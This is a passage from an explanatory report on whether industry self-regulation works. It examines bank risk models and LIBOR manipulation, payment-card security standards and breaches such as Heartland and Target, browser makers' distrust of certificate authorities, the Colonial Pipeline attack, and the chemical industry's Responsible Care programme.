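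The study covers one country in an unusual period, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere. It also found that large banks gained from the new system at the expense of smaller ones. Building an approved model is expensive, and small banks mostly stayed with the standard rules.

Since the 1990s, banks had used models of trading risk to set capital for the securities they traded. GAO found that these models often relied on a few recent, calm years, so they indicated low risk while the danger from mortgage securities was growing. Some firms had no historical data for new kinds of mortgage security and used data on corporate bonds with similar credit ratings instead. Several large banks then lost billions of dollars on securities for which their models had implied only small capital requirements.

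### Greenspan's concession

On 23 October 2008, Greenspan told a House committee that people who had trusted lenders to protect their own shareholders, "myself especially", were in "a state of shocked disbelief", according to the hearing record published by the U.S. Congress. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, asked him whether his view of the world had been wrong. Greenspan said he had found "a flaw in the model" he used to understand how the world works, though he did not know how significant or permanent it was.

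Greenspan kept some of his earlier views. When Waxman read him his old statements against regulating derivatives and asked if he had been wrong, he answered, "Partially." He thought most derivatives were working well, apart from credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults. He still believed that loan officers knew more than the Fed's best examiners.

Greenspan was shocked that banks had failed to protect their own owners, whereas critics of self-regulation usually emphasise externalities, arguing that a bank will neglect losses that fall on other people. He partly blamed error, since the data in the risk models covered only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria". If bankers simply misjudged the risk, regulators who relied on the same data could easily have made the same mistake, and many did.

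But Greenspan also described a true externality. Firms that packaged mortgages into securities believed they could sell the securities so quickly that their shareholders' money was never at risk, so they had little reason to check the loans. Buyers relied on ratings from agencies that the sellers paid. Greenspan told the committee that he now saw no choice but to make these firms keep a meaningful share of the securities they created.

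### LIBOR

LIBOR is harder to attribute to error. The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate was meant to show what banks paid to borrow from one another, and it helped set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives around the world. The banks' own trade body, the British Bankers' Association, ran it. Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court Quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR Convictions* describes how each bank on a panel stated daily the rate at which it could borrow. With a typical panel of 16 banks, the association dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

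The same banks held enormous positions whose value depended on LIBOR. If a bank in the middle of the panel raises its answer by 0.04 percentage points and stays among the middle eight, LIBOR rises by 0.005 points. A trader who receives three-month LIBOR on $10 billion then gains $125,000, and the other side of the trade loses the same amount. Traders asked the colleagues who submitted the rates for higher or lower numbers, and sometimes asked people at other banks too. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low rates to hide how much lenders were charging them.

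Regulators had reason for concern well before the scandal broke. In June 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York sent the Bank of England suggestions for making LIBOR more reliable. The bankers' association made only limited changes, and no British regulator had specific legal power over the benchmark. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. UBS paid about $1.5 billion later that year, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Fines across the industry totaled around $9 billion.

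Britain made running LIBOR a regulated activity in 2013, and the bankers' association stopped running it the next year. Regulators then moved markets to rates based on real transactions, such as the New York Fed's SOFR, which is calculated from overnight loans secured by US government bonds. A bank can still try to influence such a rate, but only through actual trades. LIBOR was out of use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

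Punishing individuals proved difficult. Britain's Serious Fraud Office won nine convictions over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025). Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, received 14 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 11. In January 2022 an American appeals court reversed the convictions of two other traders, according to the UK Supreme Court's page on Hayes's case (2025).

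In July 2025 Britain's highest court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. The press summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (UK Supreme Court, 2025) explains that a bank could often borrow at any of several rates, so the rate it submitted was a matter of opinion. Hayes admitted trying to get submitters to choose the rate within that range that suited his trades, but denied asking for rates they did not believe. The trial judge had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be honest, but whether it was honest was for the jury to decide.

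The ruling did not clear Hayes of wrongdoing, since the court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. The Serious Fraud Office did not seek a retrial. But the ruling does expose a weakness in the bankers' own rule, which required an opinion to two or more decimal places from firms that stood to gain or lose money depending on the answer. A regulator writing the rule for the public's benefit could have banned submitters from considering their bank's trades, and prosecutors could then have cited the ban.

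### The rules after the crisis

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It gave the Fed stronger powers over the largest financial groups and required regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. It also adopted a version of Greenspan's proposal by making firms that package loans into securities keep at least 5% of the risk, although regulators exempted many ordinary mortgages. The act's Collins Amendment stops large American banks from using their own models to hold less capital than the standard rules require.

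Basel III, which the Basel Committee published the same year, required banks to have more shareholders' equity. It also set a minimum ratio of capital to total assets and other exposures, without risk weights, so a bank can't improve the ratio by reporting a lower chance of default. After lenders had rapidly pulled their funding from Bear Stearns, the committee also began to require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

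Basel III kept internal models, which Behn and colleagues regard as a mistake. They argue that more complexity is unlikely to make banks safer and that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a compromise called the output floor. A bank can still use models, but they can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under the standard rules. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At the basic 8% requirement, the capital it must hold rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion.

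Countries have been slow to put the floor into effect. The European Union began at 50% in January 2025, moved to 55% in 2026 and plans to reach the full 72.5% in 2030. Britain scheduled its version to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to bar large banks from using internal models for credit risk, but the banks campaigned hard against the plan and the regulators never adopted that version. In 2026 the regulators also loosened the required ratio of capital to total assets for the largest banks.

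### Supervisors approved all this

Defenders of self-regulation can make a strong case that the crisis discredited public supervision just as much, because government oversaw all of these firms. The SEC admitted Bear Stearns to its programme and monitored it, German supervisors approved the banks' models, and central bankers discussed LIBOR's weaknesses years before the fines. Cox told Congress that he would have questioned the SEC's reliance on the Basel standards and the Fed's 10% benchmark, which had proved insufficient for commercial banks too.

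Silicon Valley Bank, a more recent example, grew very quickly by taking deposits from technology companies. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The government then protected all the depositors, including those with deposits above the limit.

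In an unusually frank review of its own part in the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but found that its own supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

The bank also had its own limits on interest-rate risk, and had broken them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with one breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, they also removed hedges against higher interest rates in order to maintain short-term profits.

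The Fed also blamed a 2018 law and its own decision to relax the rules for banks of this size. It wrote in its review that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* disputes this part of the review and puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's rapid interest rate increases. The two explanations are compatible, because capital and liquidity rules are supposed to prepare banks for shocks such as a sharp rise in interest rates.

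Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that a public regulator with legal powers is not enough. The SEC had doubtful authority over Bear Stearns, but the Fed could have compelled Silicon Valley Bank to act and moved too slowly. Still, the bank would not necessarily have been safer without supervision. Its shareholders lost almost everything, and their interest in avoiding that did not keep its managers within limits its own board had set.

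### What would settle the dispute

One way to test whether banks limit risks that fall on others is to compare decisions in which a bank has the same information but stands to lose different amounts. Bank failures alone can't answer the question, because a bank that misjudged a risk can look the same after it collapses as one that ignored other people's losses.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Benjamin Keys and colleagues tested whether American subprime mortgage lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to pass on the risk. Lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's credit score was just above 620 than if it was just below. Borrowers just above 620 should have defaulted slightly less often, but they defaulted about 10 to 25% more often. The researchers concluded that lenders had checked them less carefully because their loans were easier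 to sell. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014) argued instead that lenders used 620 as a rule of thumb for how thoroughly to check a borrower, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. If they are right, the jump in defaults at 620 is weak evidence about how lenders treat risks that fall on others.

Europe's output floor offers another way to test whether banks deliberately understate their estimates of default. Once the floor determines a bank's required capital, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, while a bank well above the floor still benefits from lower estimates. Researchers could follow both groups until 2030. If the estimates become more accurate mainly at banks where the floor has removed the reward for low ones, that would be strong evidence that banks had been deliberately understating them. If both groups keep making the same errors, the models are probably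 just bad at predicting defaults, and the case for outside control would depend more on whether supervisors can predict them better.

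## Do security rules written by industry prevent breaches?

A bank may not find out for years that it has underestimated its risks, but thieves test companies' computer security every day. Card networks have written security rules for the shops that take their cards, and browser makers have done the same for the companies that vouch for websites' identities. Both can shut out a business that breaks the rules. Supporters of these private rules argue that the threat of being shut out makes firms secure their systems without a regulator. Critics think it makes firms pay for a certificate but change little about their security.

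Card security has an externality problem like the one in banking. Testifying to Congress for Visa, Majka (2009, *Prepared testimony of W. Joseph Majka*) explained that when thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued them bear most of the loss, because Visa promises cardholders that they won't pay for fraud. A shop therefore has too little reason to protect card data unless someone makes it pay for the losses.

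### How the card standard works

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 (Cheney, 2010, *Heartland Payment Systems*). The council maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has 12 main requirements and more than 200 detailed ones. Firms must, for example, encrypt card data that they send over public networks, limit which staff can see it and test their defences regularly. The council also approves the assessors who inspect firms. It leaves enforcement of the standard to each card network (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012).

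Visa enforces PCI DSS on most shops through banks, because it has no direct contract with the shops. Its rules bind the banks in its network, including the acquirer, the bank that handles a shop's card payments. The acquirer's contract requires the shop to follow PCI DSS. If the shop doesn't, the network can fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands* warns that in the worst case the shop can no longer take cards.

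How a shop proves that it complies depends on its size. Under the usual thresholds, listed in Wikipedia's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, a shop with more than six million card transactions a year needs an annual report from an approved assessor. Shops with between 20,000 and six million generally fill in a questionnaire about themselves. According to PYMNTS's *PCI Compliance*, both groups also send the acquirer the results of a quarterly scan of their systems for weaknesses, done by an approved company. The acquirer decides what proof it wants from the smallest shops.

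In 2006 Visa offered $20 million in rewards to get large American merchants to comply, and threatened to fine acquirers up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved its compliance. By March 2009 about 90% of these merchants had proved it, which Majka credits to the rewards and fines.

The fines look too small to have done this alone. A fine of $25,000 a month comes to $300,000 a year, while complying could cost the largest merchants as much as $18 million a year, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). A large merchant that considered only those two costs would have paid the fine, so those that complied must also have worried about losing the ability to take cards or paying for a breach.

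### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems carried card payments for more than 250,000 merchants. One of its web forms contained a programming mistake about eight years old. In late 2007 intruders exploited it with an SQL injection, typing database commands into the form, which the system then ran. They spent almost six months working their way from the corporate network to the payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed through. They took about 130 million card numbers.

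Assessors had certified Heartland several times while the mistake was there. According to American Banker, the company passed another audit in April 2008, after the intruders had broken into its corporate network. After the breach, specialist investigators took six weeks to find the cause, although criminals had used the same method many times in the months before. Robert Carr, Heartland's chief executive, thought assessors might have caught the mistake if they had told one another about new attacks. He helped set up a group for payment processors to share such warnings, and firms handling about 85% of the industry's transactions joined.

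The grocery chain Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, a day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network.

The assessor Trustwave certified Target on 20 September 2013, according to Mulligan (2014), in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*. About two months later, on 27 November, thieves began copying card data at the retailer's tills, eventually taking about 40 million card numbers. They had got in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security software raised urgent alarms, but its staff did not act on them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

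The contractor's password gave access to a billing system that was technically separate from the payment network. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to the payment network, but not necessarily for the billing system. An assessor could therefore have applied the rule correctly and still missed the attackers' entry point. By the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, Target had reported $248 million in costs from the breach.

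These three cases show that a firm can hold a valid certificate while thieves are inside its network. With thousands of firms certified, three cases are too few to show that certified firms suffer as many breaches as others.

### Had the breached firms lapsed?

Visa replied that these firms had stopped complying. Ellen Richey, its chief enterprise risk officer, said in March 2009 that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach (CU Times, 2009). Majka told Congress the same month that gaps in PCI DSS controls had contributed heavily to every breach Visa had reviewed, including breaches at firms that had once passed an assessment.

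This is plausible for Target, which had two months to fall out of compliance. It fits Heartland poorly, because the faulty web form was years older than the audit. The assessors had either missed the flaw or looked only at other parts of the network. The card networks also had a stake in whether a breached firm was judged compliant. According to Digital Transactions, they typically declare such a firm non-compliant, which leads to fines and a new assessment.

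Most firms fail a strict check at some point in the year. Verizon, which assesses firms against PCI DSS, publishes the results of interim checks it makes before the annual assessment. Nearly all of the firms it checked had passed an earlier assessment. The table uses figures from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

| Year | Firms meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
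|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Compliance probably worsened less than the drop to 14.3% suggests. A firm fails if it lacks a single control, and the average firm in 2023 had more than 95% of its controls in place. Verizon blames part of the drop on the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard. Its percentages also suggest the 2023 sample contained only about 65 firms. Firms most often fell short on regular security testing, which fewer than half met in full.

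These numbers weaken Visa's argument. With 14.3% of firms fully compliant, about 86% of breached firms would be non-compliant even if complying with PCI DSS did nothing to stop thieves. In that case, ten breached firms in a row would all be non-compliant about a fifth of the time. A perfect record over hundreds of breaches would be much stronger evidence, but only if investigators judged breached firms no more strictly than others. In practice, they spend weeks searching a breached firm for the gap that let the thieves in.

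Comparing how many controls firms had in place gives better evidence for the standard. Verizon found for several years that breached companies tended to comply with fewer controls than average, according to Violino (2015). This comparison doesn't depend on any firm complying fully. But well-run firms may follow more of the standard and also have better staff and newer equipment, so the difference can't all be attributed to PCI DSS.

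### Who should pay for card fraud?

Retailers objected that they had to guard data that was valuable to thieves because of the card companies' own system. American cards still stored card details on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could easily copy. A retail trade group told Congress in 2009 that the card companies should keep the data in a few secure places instead of expecting millions of shops to protect it, according to Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House committee, suspected that the card industry cared more about moving the cost of fraud onto others than about reducing it.

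Britain had already switched to cards with chips, which are much harder to copy. Fraud losses on transactions in Britain fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But some criminals used copies of British cards in countries without chip readers, and total counterfeit fraud on British cards rose 46% between 2006 and 2007.

In October 2015, the American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. The loss now fell on the shop or the card's issuer, whichever had failed to adopt chips. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by 76% in two years, although criminals turned to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help. The networks needed no statute to do this, which counts in favour of private rules. But they acted about a decade after Britain, which supports Thompson's criticism of their priorities.

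Private contracts can also make the firm that caused a breach pay some of its cost. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*. A bill that size gives a large firm a much stronger reason to take care than $25,000 a month does.

### How browser makers punish certificate companies

A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Each major browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. If an authority is not on the list, visitors to its customers' websites see a full-page warning.

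Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. But the browser makers rather than the forum decide which authorities to trust, as DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, tells its customers.

In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. In late August an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which had a special check for Google's own sites. Investigators found that someone had used the false Google certificate against about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, probably to read people's email. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days of the user's report, and the company went bankrupt in September.

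Symantec was much harder to remove because it had issued a large share of the web's certificates. In March 2017, Google said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that the number was 127. Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and in August Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome did not finish removing the old certificates until October 2018, because removing them all at once would have triggered security warnings on many websites.

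Entrust lost browsers' trust without a known attack on users. Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, describes several years of persistent technical problems. Entrust once issued more than 26,000 certificates with a required detail missing, then was slow to withdraw them. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates after 11 November 2024, and Apple and Mozilla followed within three weeks, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called Google's decision disappointing but said the company understood what had led to it. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a rival, Sectigo.

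### Forty-seven days

Browser makers can also impose rules that the authorities dislike. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser-side members voted for the proposal, but only 11 of the 31 authorities that voted yes or no supported it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). It needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes, so it failed. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The other main browsers did the same, so the authorities had to comply anyway.

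No certificate authority voted against Apple's proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime further, to 47 days. In April 2025, 25 voted for it and five abstained (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025)). The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to SSLInsights' *CA/Browser Forum’s 47-Day Certificate Roadmap*.

A certificate records who controlled a web address on the day of a check. If the address later changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a certificate that can be used to impersonate the new owner. The authority that issued it can cancel it early, but browsers can't reliably find out about cancellations. Under the 398-day rule, an authority could also reuse a check that was up to 398 days old, so a certificate could remain valid for 796 days after the last check. By 2029, authorities will be able to reuse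 a check for only 10 days and certificates will last at most 47 days, which cuts the maximum to 57 days.

Website operators must do most of the work, but they have no vote in the forum. Replacing a certificate by hand every six or seven weeks is impractical, so they will need software to do it. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained, warned that some sites might give up encrypted connections (AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*). The certificate authorities have less reason to object, since several of them sell the software.

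### Why browser makers are stricter than card networks

When a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, the browser turns visitors away from websites that use the authority's certificates. The owners of those websites have to buy certificates elsewhere, which is easy because dozens of other authorities sell nearly identical ones. By contrast, if a trade association expels a firm for breaking a code of conduct, the firm's customers may never hear of it.

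Card networks formally have similar power but more reason not to use it. Visa and the banks in its network earn money when people shop at Target, whereas Google collects no fee from Entrust and loses users' confidence if someone spies on them through Chrome. After the Heartland breach, Visa removed the company from its list of compliant processors but did not penalise merchants that kept using it, and restored it to the list within about two months.

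Mistakes are also easier to see in web certificates than in card security, where an assessor's report goes privately to the acquirer. Since 2018 Chrome has required certificate authorities to enter new certificates in public logs, where any researcher can search for errors. The authorities must then explain their mistakes in a public forum.

None of this gives the accused company much protection. A broker whom FINRA expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a court, but Entrust had no comparable public body to appeal to. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it helps decide which of its competitors can stay in business. In 2024 the European Union partly limited this power with a law that makes browsers recognise certain certificates from authorities that its member states approve. Hundreds of security researchers objected that the law would make it harder for browsers to drop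 a bad authority. The law lets browser makers take temporary measures when they have well-founded security concerns.

This kind of enforcement is unusually easy to apply to certificate companies because there are few of them, they sell one simple product, and a handful of browser makers control their access to customers.

### The pipeline that postponed its review

No private company had such power over American pipelines, and the government had barely used its own. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for screening airline passengers, published voluntary security guidelines for pipeline companies. GAO found in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security branch had been down to one employee in 2014 and still had only six.

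On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel, found that criminals had encrypted some of its office computers. They had entered with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days to stop the attack from spreading, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of stations ran out. Colonial had been putting off a voluntary TSA review of its cybersecurity. Its chief executive attributed the delay to the pandemic and a move to new offices.

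The TSA issued a compulsory directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. Companies that ran critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours, appoint someone officials could reach at any time, and compare their security with the old guidelines within 30 days. In July, a second directive required specific defences against ransomware and a recovery plan. The TSA could move this fast because Congress had given it emergency powers after the attacks of September 2001, and it could have used those powers before Colonial was hit.

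Operators complained that the TSA had consulted them too little. They said the July directive applied rules for office computers to the equipment that controls pumps and valves, where installing an urgent software update can mean stopping the flow of fuel. They also thought the deadlines were unrealistic. The TSA accepted part of this criticism and lengthened the reporting deadline to 24 hours. In July 2022 it also replaced many of the detailed instructions with goals, such as keeping the control system running if the office network fails. Operators now propose how to meet the goals, and the TSA approves their plans. Industry groups welcomed the change.

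In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the TSA needed to track more carefully whether operators had done what the 2021 directives required, and to follow up when they had not. The TSA had imposed compulsory rules on every critical operator within weeks, but it took much longer to check whether operators were complying. In November 2024 the agency proposed permanent regulations to replace the directives, which it had been renewing every year.

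Nobody has shown that the directives prevented an attack. But Colonial had postponed its own review, and the directives no longer let firms do that. Standards for the electric grid also went from voluntary to compulsory after the 2003 blackout.

### Do laws do any better?

The best-known statistical evidence on legislation comes from laws that require companies to disclose breaches. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states passed similar laws over the next few years. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used this staggered timing in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using state counts of identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. This method accounted for lasting differences between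 states and for nationwide trends.

"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. In a state where breaches would otherwise have led to 1,000 identity thefts, a law would have prevented about 61.

The effect is modest and not very certain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never report to the FTC, and a letter about a breach may prompt some of them to report, which would hide part of a law's benefit. National companies may also have improved their security everywhere once a few large states had laws, in which case comparing states would understate the effect. Because the study measured identity theft rather than breaches, the laws may have worked mainly by letting people cancel cards and watch their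 accounts, while companies' security stayed the same.

No comparable study has measured the effect of PCI DSS, so the 6.1% estimate for disclosure laws doesn't prove that law works better than private rules. Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure laws because states adopted them at different times and the FTC was already counting identity thefts.

The FTC can also take action against a company for careless security, as it did with the retailer TJX after a hacker stole tens of millions of card numbers. It judges whether a company's precautions were reasonable for the data it held instead of checking them against a fixed list, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-531*. Card networks could fine a shop for a first offence, but the FTC told senators in 2014 that it could seek fines for poor data security only in limited cases, such as those involving children's online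 information or credit reports.

Newer laws, such as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, go further. The act covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. Its timetable has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix flaws for as long as they support the products. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of most ordinary products may still check their own compliance.

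A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a detailed rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. A separate 2023 SEC rule already requires listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

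### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could fairly test outside inspection by comparing how often thieves steal card data from shops just above and just below the card networks' threshold of six million transactions a year. Shops above the line normally need an assessor and those below it can usually assess themselves, but the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Researchers would have to use each shop's level before any breach, because a network can move a shop into the top level at its discretion. They would also need many years of data from several countries, because few shops handle close to six million transactions.

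If the shops just above the line had clearly fewer breaches than those just below it, the inspections would be worth their cost. If the breach rates were the same, an assessor's certificate would add little to a questionnaire. PCI DSS itself might still be useful, since shops on both sides of the line have to follow it.

To test the standard, researchers would need assessors' records, made before any breach, of which controls each firm had in place. They could then follow firms of similar size and type for a year and count the breaches, using compulsory incident reports so that firms couldn't hide them. If firms with few missing controls had far fewer breaches, Visa's defence would be much stronger, because nobody would have judged a victim's compliance after the theft.

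## Do voluntary programmes improve the firms that join?

A shop that follows nearly all of the payment card security standard may have fewer breaches because the standard works, or because its managers are careful about everything. The same doubt applies to any voluntary programme whose members have good records. Supporters think membership changes a firm, because its managers learn from better-run rivals and don't want to look bad in front of them. Critics think careless firms join to look like careful ones. If the trade association can't see what its members do, or won't punish them for breaking the rules, a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its rules.

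Researchers have tested these claims most thoroughly on American chemical companies, which have to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to the industry's programme.

### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* showing that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one could hurt the reputation of the others. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

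The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to take part. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents in chemical processes, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company decided how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

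Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Outside checks began in 1996, when members could volunteer for a review of their management systems, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for violations of the law. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. It launched the scheme in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. By 2002 membership committed a firm to little beyond obeying the law. The law already required 75% of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness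 of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

### How a useless programme can look effective

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary scheme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. The economist David Levine told Congress that this proves little, because a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join (Levine, 2012, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*).

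He asked the committee to imagine 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the scheme's methods, which in this example do nothing. Two years later, some have fallen below the average by luck, and only those can join. These members now have lower injury rates than their competitors, and their rates fell after they adopted the methods. Even a researcher who compared each member with its own past would credit the scheme with a fall that was due to luck.

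In the chemical industry, the selection effect was reversed. King and Lenox found that companies in Responsible Care in 1990 had dirtier plants than other companies in the same lines of business. The members were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. A simple comparison of members and non-members would therefore make the programme look responsible for pollution it did not cause.

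### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size making that kind of product.

After 1990, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between companies. But that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Membership in their sample grew only from 130 companies to 160.

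King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The average yearly improvement in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members. This difference remained significant after they allowed for lasting differences between companies, which makes it stronger evidence against the programme than the comparison based on late joiners. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

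The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Terry Yosie of the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes and that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative.

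Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To address the selection effect, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

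Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. The typical plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled nearly four years of cuts.

That estimate depends on the assumption that events at one plant don't affect pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise whether or not it had joined the programme. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size in most of its calculations and an increase of 7 to 9% in several others. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution at the average plant.

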